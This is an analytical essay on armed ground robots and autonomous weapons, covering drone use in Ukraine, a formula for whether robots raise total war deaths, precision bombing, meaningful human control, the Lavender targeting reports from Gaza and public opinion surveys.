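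But this record doesn't show that human control does nothing. UN monitors count the people operators hit, but they can't count those the operators saw and spared. Nobody has a comparable record of autonomous drones in the same towns, and software set to attack any moving vehicle could have done much more harm. Because operators control the drones, a court could also hold someone responsible. That matters to anyone worried about a responsibility gap, although the possibility has so far protected few people in Kherson.

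Commanders can also exercise control through the orders they give. During a temporary local ceasefire in October 2026 around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region. The armies presumably had the same drones, cameras and operators as before, but their commanders had decided to stop. The only casualties HRMMU documented were from mines, which nobody could call off.

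Small drones are only a partial guide to what ground robots would do. A small drone can catch a moving car, which most ground robots could not. Its operator also sees from above, while a ground robot's operator usually looks through a camera near the ground and relies on a separate drone to see the surroundings. But a robot with a machine gun can wait, fire a warning shot and let someone walk away, which a drone that destroys itself in the attack can't do. How an operator uses those options will depend on his orders and on whether anyone punishes him for ignoring the law.

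### Attacks without an operator

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make these machines more autonomous. Ukrainian operators control ground robots by satellite, by direct radio or through networks that pass signals from one device to another, and Russian jamming can disrupt all of these. The satellite links are also subject to limits set by SpaceX, which runs them. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it catches on trees and stones and breaks. Axe says Ukrainian units therefore put several control systems on each robot.

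Hills and plants block a ground robot's signal more than a flying drone's, and 24 Kanal mentions artificial intelligence as one possible solution. 24 Kanal also says that robots dropped behind Russian lines travel to their assigned targets autonomously. If that's accurate, the robots steer themselves, but someone has still chosen where they go. Zinkevych told CNN that he could imagine automating some processes but doubted that fully autonomous weapons belonged on the battlefield. He asked how anyone could be sure that the software would tell a friend from an enemy.

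HRMMU notes that some short-range drones have no camera and follow a programmed route to a set of coordinates. Nobody steers them at the end, but a person chooses the coordinates, much as a gunner does. Others, like the Bumblebee, finish an attack on a target that an operator has already selected.

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't say that the drones had killed anyone, or show that they had operated autonomously in any particular attack. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

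There are similar claims from Ukraine. In 2023, the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone said that the drone had already attacked targets autonomously on a small scale. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both had a reason to exaggerate, since the developer was selling its drone and the intelligence service was warning about an enemy's. Neither identified a person whom the software had chosen and killed.

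Such an attack would be very hard for outsiders to verify. The wreckage might show that a drone carried a computer capable of selecting targets, but not whether the computer was doing so when the drone hit someone. Video of the last few seconds could look the same whether an operator or the software chose the target. An investigator would need the drone's records or testimony from the people who launched it, and the army under investigation usually controls access to both.

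## Whether robots would replace bombardment or add to it

An army that buys armed robots can keep its artillery and aircraft. Robots that kill fewer people per attack than bombs can still raise the total number of deaths, depending on how much bombing they replace and how much extra fighting they lead to, including wars the army would otherwise have stayed out of.

### A formula for total deaths

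A simple formula puts these effects together:

$$T = B\times[(1-s)+s\times r]\times f$$

- $T$ is the total number of deaths once the army has robots.
- $B$ is the number of people bombardment would have killed without them.
- $s$ is the share of that toll that comes from attacks the robots replace.
- $r$ is the robots' toll relative to the bombing they replace.
- $f$ is the amount of fighting relative to what there would have been without robots, so 1 means no change.

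Suppose bombardment would have killed 1,000 people, and a robot attack kills 40% as many people as the bombing it replaces ($r=0.4$). If robots replace half the bombardment, the remaining bombs kill 500 people and the robots kill 200, for a total of 700. Fighting would then have to increase by more than about 43% ($1{,}000/700$) before more people died than without robots. If robots replace only a tenth of the bombardment, the total is 940, and an increase in fighting of about 6% would bring deaths back to 1,000.

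| Share of bombardment replaced ($s$) | Deaths if fighting stays the same | Rise in fighting that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | any rise adds deaths |
| 0.1 | 940 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 43% |
| 1 | 400 | 150% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the true value of $r$ is unknown. It could be above 1 for robots that carry a tonne of explosives into a street.

The formula applies only if any extra fighting involves the same mix of bombs and robots as the rest. If the extra attacks all come from robots, it takes more of them to offset the reduction in deaths. Suppose the 1,000 deaths come from 100 bombings that kill ten people each. Replacing ten bombings with robot attacks that kill four people each saves 60 lives, and 15 additional robot attacks would offset that reduction. If robots replaced 50 bombings, it would take 75 additional robot attacks to offset the reduction.

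### Soldiers or shells

John Matsumura, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, expected ground robots to replace much heavy firepower. In *War robots will lessen killing*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he argued that a robot can stand between soldiers and the enemy, which gives commanders more time before they have to decide whether to call in larger weapons. If he is right, $s$ could be high.

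So far, robots in Ukraine seem to have replaced mainly soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that robots increasingly hold the front line for Ukraine's outnumbered army. The newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine, in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), reports that the roughly 112,000 robot missions Ukraine logged this year by early September were for supply and evacuation. These robots replace soldiers, while the artillery keeps firing as before.

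The armed robots also do a lot of infantry work. Andrii Biletskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, says in Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* that the corps wants them to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. In one operation, a robot with a machine gun pinned down attacking Russians while drones struck them from above. The 28 robots that Axe described near the Russian lines were also attempting an assault that infantry would once have made.

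Some robot attacks might have replaced bombardment. NC13, a unit of the corps, put three bombs on a trailer, had it pulled onto a bridge the Russians used for supplies, and blew up the bridge. Armies usually use aircraft, missiles or artillery for this. NC13 also uses small robots called Hyenas to carry explosives to enemy dugouts. A mechanic mentioned a 20 kg charge, about as much explosive as in two or three heavy artillery shells. Gunners might need many more shells than that to hit a dugout. But Reuters doesn't say what the unit would have done without the robots, so we can't estimate $s$ from these attacks.

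Using robots in place of infantry could also reduce bombing indirectly. In 2008 the United States and its allies had about 70,000 troops in Afghanistan, compared with about 145,000 in Iraq, a smaller country. One explanation for the high number of civilians killed by air strikes in Afghanistan was that the coalition had too few soldiers and relied on aircraft instead. Robots that could do the work of the missing soldiers might have made some of those strikes unnecessary. Today's robots mostly can't do that work. NC13's deputy commander says they struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

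The use of short-range drones in Ukraine may indicate whether ground robots would replace bombardment or add to it. These drones killed more civilians in June 2026 than in December 2025, while artillery and rockets killed fewer. That is consistent with drones replacing some shelling, but total civilian deaths from these weapons still rose from 101 to 116. Two months are far too few to establish a trend, and the armies may have fired less artillery for other reasons.

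### Guided bombs and the targets they made possible

Guided bombs have a much longer record. They made up roughly 8% of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War, 29% in Kosovo in 1999, 60% in the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a more precise weapon simply replaced a less precise one, air forces should have dropped far fewer bombs and killed far fewer people.

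In *Sanctuary from Above*, an article in Air Force Magazine, Meilinger (2015) argues that guided bombs greatly reduced the number of civilians killed by air power. The defence analyst Carl Conetta (2017) is much more sceptical. He estimates that destroying a target might now take an eighth as many aircraft and 2% as many bombs as in the Vietnam era. But the United States dropped more than 70,000 bombs on Afghanistan and more than 150,000 on Iraq and Syria between 2001 and 2020. Conetta argues that precision made wars more frequent and encouraged air forces to use up the added safety by attacking riskier targets, such as buildings in crowded towns.

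Similarly, drivers may drive faster because their cars have better brakes. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who studied car safety rules. It can cancel some or all of the benefit of a safety improvement.

The total amount of bombing did fall, though. US aircraft dropped more than 7 million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Even if every one of Conetta's 220,000 bombs had weighed 2,000 pounds, the total would have been 220,000 tons, about 3% as much. The wars were very different, so guided bombs don't explain the whole drop, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that precision led to more bombing overall. Conetta also cites 160,000 dead in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq. Those figures cover the wars and the chaos that followed, and the United States would probably have invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001 whatever bombs it had.

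His claim about riskier targets has better support. In March and April 2003, US forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders with guided weapons. The strikes killed none of the leaders but more than 100 civilian bystanders, according to Amos Fox, who writes about military theory. An air force with unguided bombs would have had little reason to try to hit one man in one house, because its bombs would probably have missed the house.

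Fox calls the wider pattern the "Precision Paradox". An accurate strike often fails to achieve its purpose, so the attacker strikes again, and civilian deaths accumulate. The battle for Mosul against the Islamic State lasted almost ten months despite heavy use of guided weapons. Fox concludes that precise and imprecise bombing are about equally destructive, but he admits that he can't support this with numbers, because the battle can't be repeated with unguided bombs. His examples show that precision accomplished less than its advocates promised. To show that it did as much harm as unguided bombing, he would also need to count the unguided bombs that failed to achieve their purpose.

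The laws of war could produce the same effect with robots. Suppose a commander is hiding in a flat, and bombing it would be expected to kill eight of his neighbours. If eight deaths are excessive for one commander, the proportionality rule forbids the bombing, and nobody dies. Sending a robot expected to kill one neighbour might be lawful. Although the robot is much less deadly than the bomb, it would then add an attack instead of replacing one, and one more neighbour would be expected to die. As robots get better at sparing civilians, an army can lawfully make more attacks of this kind.

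### Bogosian's model

If robots do replace infantry, they save the lives of soldiers, whom the formula above doesn't count. Kyle Bogosian, the former artilleryman who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, includes those soldiers in his model and asks how much more war would cancel the gain.

He assumes that half of those killed in war are civilians, a figure from a 1989 study by William Eckhardt that covered several centuries. If both sides replaced all their soldiers with robots, and the robots killed civilians at the same rate as soldiers do, only the civilian half of the deaths would remain. Total deaths would then rise only if the frequency of war more than doubled. In general, if civilians are a share $c$ of the dead, the frequency of war has to increase by a factor of more than $1/c$ for total deaths to rise. If civilians were 75% of the dead, an increase of more than a third would be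 enough.

*On AI weapons* gives estimates of $c$ for recent wars, which lead to very different thresholds.

| War | Civilian share of the dead | Fighting must multiply by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% | 6–12 |
| War against the Islamic State | 28% | 3.6 |
| Bosnia | 40% | 2.5 |
| Georgia, 2008 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Kosovo | 73–84% | 1.2–1.4 |

Bogosian thinks even a rise of a third is unlikely, because governments have many other reasons to avoid war, including the danger to their own civilians.

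Bogosian also expresses the threshold as a share of war's total cost to a government. His undergraduate paper on the expected utility of war found that, when half the dead are civilians, robots would raise total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of that cost. Suppose a government puts the cost of a war at 90 units, counting money, trade, lost votes and dead soldiers. The model predicts more deaths if losing machines instead of soldiers would reduce that cost by more than 30 units, and fewer if the reduction is smaller. He thinks either outcome is possible, and that robots would do more good in wars for a country's own security and more harm in foreign interventions and peacekeeping, where governments are especially reluctant to lose soldiers.

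The threshold of double the fighting assumes that both sides use robots. If only one side has them, people on the other side will still die. Bogosian's figures for the Iraq War are 4,800 dead coalition troops, 35,000 dead Iraqi combatants and 100,000 dead civilians. If robots had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, 135,000 of these 139,800 people would still have died. An increase in fighting of less than 4% would have cancelled out the lives saved.

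Bogosian accepts that the worry makes more sense for wars like that one. He replies that the long counterinsurgency campaigns that follow such invasions do good at least half the time, so more of them might be good. Readers who think those campaigns did more harm than good will draw the opposite conclusion from the same model.

He also finds the worry itself ugly, since it seems to imply that soldiers should die to discourage politicians from going to war, and that armies should give up medics and body armour. But someone can predict that robots will lead to more wars without recommending that soldiers die to prevent them. A government whose soldiers wear body armour also still has many deaths to explain, while one with an army of robots might have almost none.

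### Public support for attacks without risk to soldiers

Several survey experiments have tested whether people support the use of force more readily when it doesn't endanger their own troops. For one experiment in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke gave American adults a made-up news story about a US plan to attack al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Each person read one randomly assigned version, in which the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 people and on 1,202 people recruited online.

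In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If 40 in 100 readers of the drone story had given it their fullest support, about 32 in 100 readers of the paratrooper story would have done so. The difference was somewhat larger in the online sample. Readers expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, which suggests that danger to the troops explains the difference. However, a large share supported the attack in every version, and drones drew no more support than crewed aircraft.

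Walsh and Schulzke also looked for a moral hazard, which arises when people take bigger risks because someone else will bear the harm. About 1,150 people read that US forces would help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Some read that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and others read that they probably wouldn't. If drones created a moral hazard, people who read about drones should have cared less about the alternatives. But reading that the alternatives would probably work lowered support for the attack by about 10 to 20 percentage points whether it involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Fewer than 400 people read about each type of attack, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them.

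In another experiment, they varied the purpose of the attack and found that drones increased support for counterterrorism and other kinds of mission. In *Prone to Drone*, Shelby also found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces, and so supported military force more.

Walsh later cast doubt on his own finding. People who read that a government has chosen drones may assume, for example, that the conflict is too dangerous for soldiers, and that assumption could affect their answers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new experiments in which the weather determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two.

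The experiments suggest that removing the danger to soldiers has little or no effect on public support. But none of them involved ground robots, and they measured opinions about imaginary attacks. Governments sometimes go to war without public support, or avoid wars that voters would accept. Even a small effect could matter if robots replace little bombing. When $s$ is 0.1, a 6% rise in fighting would cancel the gain, and no survey can rule out a rise that small.

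### Remotely operated robots and troops on the ground

Robots could make governments more willing to fight whether or not they were autonomous. Bogosian points out that remotely operated vehicles remove a deterrent to war just as autonomous ones do, because neither puts a soldier in danger. If states banned autonomous weapons but bought remotely operated robots to protect their troops, $f$ could rise by about as much. Autonomy would add to the effect mainly by letting an army use more robots than it has operators. The drones in the survey experiments also had human pilots, so software choosing targets can't explain any extra support they received.

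Governments with strong air forces can already attack with little danger to their own people. NATO fought its 1999 war against Yugoslavia without sending in ground troops and lost no one in combat. In another war like that, ground robots would reduce that danger very little. They could make a bigger difference where a government needs forces on the ground to hold a town or search houses, because aircraft can't do these jobs and some of the soldiers who do them are killed.

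The United States pulled its troops out of Somalia after 18 of them died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993. Many people concluded that Americans wouldn't tolerate casualties, although some researchers found that support for the mission had fallen before the battle. Capable robots might have stayed longer and killed more Somalis. But the experience in Somalia also made American officials reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the following year, when the killers were often men with machetes at roadblocks. If robots had made it easier to send a force there, $f$ would have risen, and the formula would have included the extra fighting but not the people the force saved.

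## How much control people have over bombs, shells and mines

When an army sends an autonomous robot instead of dropping a bomb, it gives up only as much human control as it had over the bomb. That control may be limited, since a gun crew may not know whom its shells will hit, and a pilot may never see the building he destroys. Campaigners and diplomats usually talk about keeping human control, which assumes that armies already have it.

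Control is easier to compare if we split it into five questions:

- Who chose the target?
- Who saw the people there?
- Who could foresee what the weapon would do?
- Who could stop it after launch?
- Who answers for it if the wrong people die?

### Shells and the people who fire them

In Bogosian's account of an artillery mission, the officer who wants an enemy position shelled may rely on intelligence analysed by others. The observer, the fire direction centre and the gun crew then each do their part, under permissions set beforehand.

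An officer or observer chooses the target, and at best the observer sees it. The gun crew can foresee roughly where the shells will land, because they know how widely shells scatter. A shell fired at a target 15 km away is in the air for most of a minute, and nobody can call it back, though the observer can stop the next ones. Bogosian says that when innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were wrong, and he thinks an engineer or programmer would take the blame for a robot in the same way. Holding a programmer responsible may be harder, because a military court can try a commander but usually has no authority over a programmer at a private company.

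Gunners sometimes fire without an observer watching the target. In Vietnam, American gunners fired a large share of their shells this way, at map coordinates where the enemy might be. A person picked each location, but often nobody knew who was there, if anyone was.

### A bomb dropped through cloud

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has spoken to more than fifty people involved in military targeting, describes a routine air strike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that doesn't state the organisation's own position. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot flies within range of the target, and the bomb's computer displays a suggested release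 time. The pilot presses a switch, and GPS guides the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

It's debatable whether this pilot exercises meaningful control. Ekelhof thinks we should ask about the whole organisation instead. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes the six phases that NATO uses:

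1. The commander turns political aims into military objectives.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets that the commander approves.
3. Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the results.

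The pilot becomes involved only in the fifth phase of targeting, and by one estimate intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. People exercise a good deal of control over a bomb dropped this way, but most of it before anyone loads the aircraft.

Many people can share control over an attack without any of them having enough. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber dropped five GPS-guided bombs on a building in Belgrade that its planners thought was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. By the American account, the CIA had located the office incorrectly, and later checks relied on databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts but failed to get the attack stopped. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six. China has never accepted that the attack was a mistake.

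### Missiles that look for radars

In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz uses the radar-guided missile to show how little control armies already have. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile. After it has flown some distance, its seeker switches on, detects a radar and steers the missile into it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch or can recall it. Horowitz points out that the radar could be on top of a school or a hospital. In April 1999 a NATO missile of this kind missed its target, a Yugoslav radar, flew into Bulgaria and hit a house in Sofia, though it hurt nobody.

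Horowitz still considers a human accountable for such a missile, as for any weapon back to the bow and arrow. Many diplomats don't count it as autonomous because, as Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a pilot who fires at a particular radar has already selected the target, and the missile's sensors only help it to hit. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, instead flies over an area, compares any radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and attacks a match without further approval. Its users choose only the area and the kind of radar to destroy.

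The missile and the Harpy differ in degree. Sari notes that if the pilot lets the missile search a wide enough area for any radar of the right type, it does much the same job as a Harpy.

Landmines give people even less control. A soldier chooses where to bury the mine, but it explodes when someone steps on it, possibly decades later. The UN's disarmament office lists mines among weapons with autonomous functions, but Sari reports that states in the UN expert group widely treat them as outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A mine doesn't compare possible targets or apply any criteria. Mines also have their own treaty rules.

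### The five questions applied

| | Who chose the target | Who saw the people there | Who could foresee the effect | Who could stop it after launch | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery mission | Officer or observer | The observer, if there is one | Fire direction centre and crew, within a known scatter | Nobody, for shells in the air | The commander, and anyone who was careless |
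| Planned air strike | Staff and commander | Perhaps analysts, hours or days earlier | Planners, if their intelligence is right | Nobody, after release | The commander who approved it |
| Radar-seeking missile | The pilot | Perhaps nobody | The pilot, if the missile finds the right radar | Nobody | The pilot and commander |
| Landmine | Nobody | Nobody | The soldier knows what it does but not to whom | Nobody, until someone clears it | Whoever ordered it laid, if anyone can find out |
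| Remotely operated robot | The operator | The operator, by camera | The operator | The operator, until he fires | The operator and commander |
| Autonomous robot | The commander chose the kind of target, and software the individual | Perhaps nobody | The commander, in outline | A supervisor, if the link works | The commander, and perhaps the makers |

The remotely operated robot gives people more control than anything else in the table, because its operator chooses the target, sees it and can hold fire. This control protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them, as the drone attacks around Kherson showed.

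How much control people have over an autonomous robot depends on how the army uses it. If a commander confines it to one building for ten minutes and keeps a working radio link, people have far more control over it than over a minefield. If it roams a city for a week without a link, they have much less control over it than over most shells.

### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The best-known philosophical account of it came five years later, from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven at Delft University of Technology. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, as Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise it, people are responsible for what they do if they act through a mechanism that responds to reasons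 and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for technology:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The "system" can include those people and their organisation as well as the machine.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

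An artillery unit can meet the tracking condition until it fires, because the observer can call off the attack if a child walks into view. The shell cannot respond to changes while it is in the air, so the unit fails the condition for most of a minute. A robot might respond to the child at the last moment, but only if its software can recognise children. It may also act long after anyone last considered the situation.

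Suppose an observer sees fighters in a farmyard, and a civilian arrives there at random about once every two hours and stays. After $t$ hours, the chance that at least one civilian has arrived is

$$1-e^{-t/2}.$$

If a shell lands 45 seconds after the last human decision, the chance that a civilian has arrived in the meantime is about 0.6%. If the officer instead sends a robot that attacks the people in the yard six hours later, the chance is 95%. Even if the robot's software recognises nine civilians out of ten, the chance that it misses at least one new arrival is about 26%. It would have to recognise about 998 in 1,000 to bring that down to 0.6%. The comparison leaves out anyone who was there from the start. The observer may have missed a family in the farmhouse whom the robot might see from the doorway.

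Artillery normally meets the tracing condition, since the crew and their commander know what shells do and that they may have to answer for the results. A robot meets it if its commander has trained with it and knows what mistakes it makes. A responsibility gap could open if the engineer understands the software but only the officer knows the village where the robot is used, because neither could then have foreseen the error.

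### Limits set before launch

Nathan Wood, the philosopher who argued against robots that shoot to kill, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. Wood (2026) imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) and forgetting that a colleague is coming who could fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat can't respond to that moral reason, but he still controls it and has only been forgetful. He says the same of a smart thermostat that learns what he finds comfortable, even if he can adjust it only early in the morning. Similarly, an officer who sets a robot's type of target and area of operation before launch can control it without watching it. Wood complains that definitions requiring a human to supervise the weapon throughout are disguised bans on autonomous weapons.

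People can control a device and still misuse it. An office contains few surprises, and the worst that its thermostat can do is fairly easy to foresee. An officer has comparable control over a robot only if the limits set on it let him foresee what it may attack. That is much easier when the targets are tanks in a desert than when they are people in a town.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, likewise thinks that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call a Dutch proposal that places human control at the planning stage "overly permissive". They also think that other definitions are too strict, and that no single formula can suit every weapon and use. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*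 doubts that the phrase adds much, because the law already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control". They find four common elements in existing definitions: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene in time, predictable behaviour, and accountability from design to disposal. They think requiring that people be able to intervene defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous machine, because enemies jam radio links and the machine's advantage is its speed.

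Their alternative comes from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them decide how. They illustrate it with a fictional, unarmed ground robot that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route and orders the robot to report back before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The robot's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

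That is sensible when the robot is carrying a dying soldier. But an armed robot might have orders to ask before attacking a house where there may be civilians. If it loses its link and attacks because it calculates that the commander's purpose justifies doing so, his later approval or disapproval makes no difference to the people in the house.

Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions, and therefore of responsibility, always leads to the deployment of an autonomous robot. But a robot can't answer for exceeding its orders, as a lieutenant would have to, so the commander would take the blame for a judgement he didn't make. "Command" is a more accurate word than "control" for what the officer in charge of such robots does, but that doesn't show that he has enough influence over whom they kill.

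### Target lists in Gaza

According to Ekelhof, NATO members found in the Balkans and Libya that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. She expected armies to use software to find more, and warned in 2018 that a program that determines what analysts see could matter as much as one that fires a weapon.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such a program, called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked about 37,000. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. They said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early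 weeks of the war, and that it often bombed such men at home with unguided bombs.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of those names would be mistakes. The report doesn't say that the army attacked everyone on the list.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that the army didn't carry out attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

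Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each attack. The army said that its rules had changed but had always complied with the law. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli military database had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If all the others were civilians, the civilian share was 83%. However, the database may leave out fighters whom the army couldn't name, and the army disputed the figures. Nobody has published a count of how many people died because a program suggested a target.

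Sari classes programs of this kind as decision support, because at least one person stands between the program and the bomb. By that test, humans controlled these attacks, and a treaty against autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied. But if the officers' account is accurate, the person mostly confirmed what the software had chosen. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior decision-makers who trust AI tools too much than about the weapons themselves. People still decided how many civilian deaths to permit. An officer who had studied each name for an hour could have lawfully refused some attacks, but the bombs would have killed just as many neighbours in those he approved.

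### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and people on both sides of the robot debate could cite it as a precedent. Its preamble is mostly about the harm mines do, stating that they kill or maim hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and hold back reconstruction and keep refugees from going home for years after a war.

But whether the convention bans a mine depends on who or what sets it off. A Claymore, the kind of mine that US soldiers mounted on a small robot in Iraq, is legal if a soldier fires it by hand and illegal if it has a tripwire, although the explosive and steel balls are the same. The convention also bans mines that destroy themselves after a few days or weeks, even though these would avoid much of the long-term harm.

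States seem to have banned anti-personnel mines because of whom they killed, and to have used human control to decide which mines to ban. The convention allows mines that a soldier sets off himself, which could suggest that lack of control was the real objection. But a soldier at the switch can also see that the person on the path is a child, and the convention doesn't ban mines designed for vehicles, even though nobody controls who drives over those either. Five European states that border Russia left the convention in late 2025 and early 2026, saying that they might need the mines for their defence. They evidently believe that military need can outweigh the objection to these mines, whatever its basis.

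### A kind of target and a particular person

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) covers attacks whose planners don't set the specific time and place where the weapon will use force. Sensors compare the people or objects they detect with a stored profile, and a match triggers the attack. The group wants to ban the use of such weapons against people, but thinks this wouldn't be enough by itself.

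Autonomous robots are like Harpies and mines in that their users don't fix where and when they will strike. The users of remotely operated robots do, as do the users of most shells and guided bombs. Anyone who objects to weapons whose users haven't fixed this must therefore object to some weapons that armies have used for decades, but not to most of the armed ground robots now in Ukraine.

The law partly supports drawing the line there. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC thinks users of an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launch. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty applies to the specific person or object attacked, which nobody knows until the weapon finds it. Someone should have checked a farmyard before gunners shell it, but nobody has checked the individual people a robot finds when it searches a district for fighters.

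That difference holds for most bombs and shells, but not for the unobserved shelling in Vietnam or, if the officers are right, for approvals that took 20 seconds. But a soldier checks the man on the stairs to avoid killing the wrong man. If software could check him as reliably, an objector would have to say that being picked out by a machine wrongs him even when the machine is right about him. Purves and colleagues' argument about reasons comes close to that, and it applies specifically to autonomous weapons.

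## Whether people still object when casualties are equal

Suppose software could pick out the right man on the stairs as reliably as a soldier. Surveys can show how many people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill, and how many would change their minds if it made fewer mistakes than a person. Whether letting it choose would wrong the man is a moral question that surveys can't settle.

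In 2018, 61% of 18,795 people opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Support was 50% in India and 24% in the United States. The question explained that these weapons would choose and attack targets by themselves, but it gave no casualty figures, so the opponents could include both people who expected the weapons to kill civilians by mistake and people who would reject even a flawless weapon.

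### Horowitz's experiments

The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans, including most of the military personnel she surveyed, opposed autonomous weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

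Neither result measures what people think when casualties are equal, because a weapon that protects troops changes who dies. A person can accept such a weapon and still think that losing human control is bad, just less bad than losing soldiers. Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that surveys like this don't measure conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that simple questions are flawed too, because the answers mix views about autonomy with views about weapons in general. For example, a pacifist would oppose both autonomous and piloted drones.

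Military need still matters to Americans. In a 2025 Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already building them.

### Two drones and one village

The experiment closest to the fixed-deaths test compares two drones. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 American adults online in June 2022. Their *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022) had suggested that the public would disapprove of autonomous weapons, and they wanted to find out what that disapproval depended on.

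Each participant read a randomly assigned version of a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, a jihadist group, in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can attack with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one drone, and a computer program does so for the other. Both keep the troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants then said which drone the commander should use.

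The article gives the 7% in this table. The other percentages are rough conversions of its odds ratios.

| What people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

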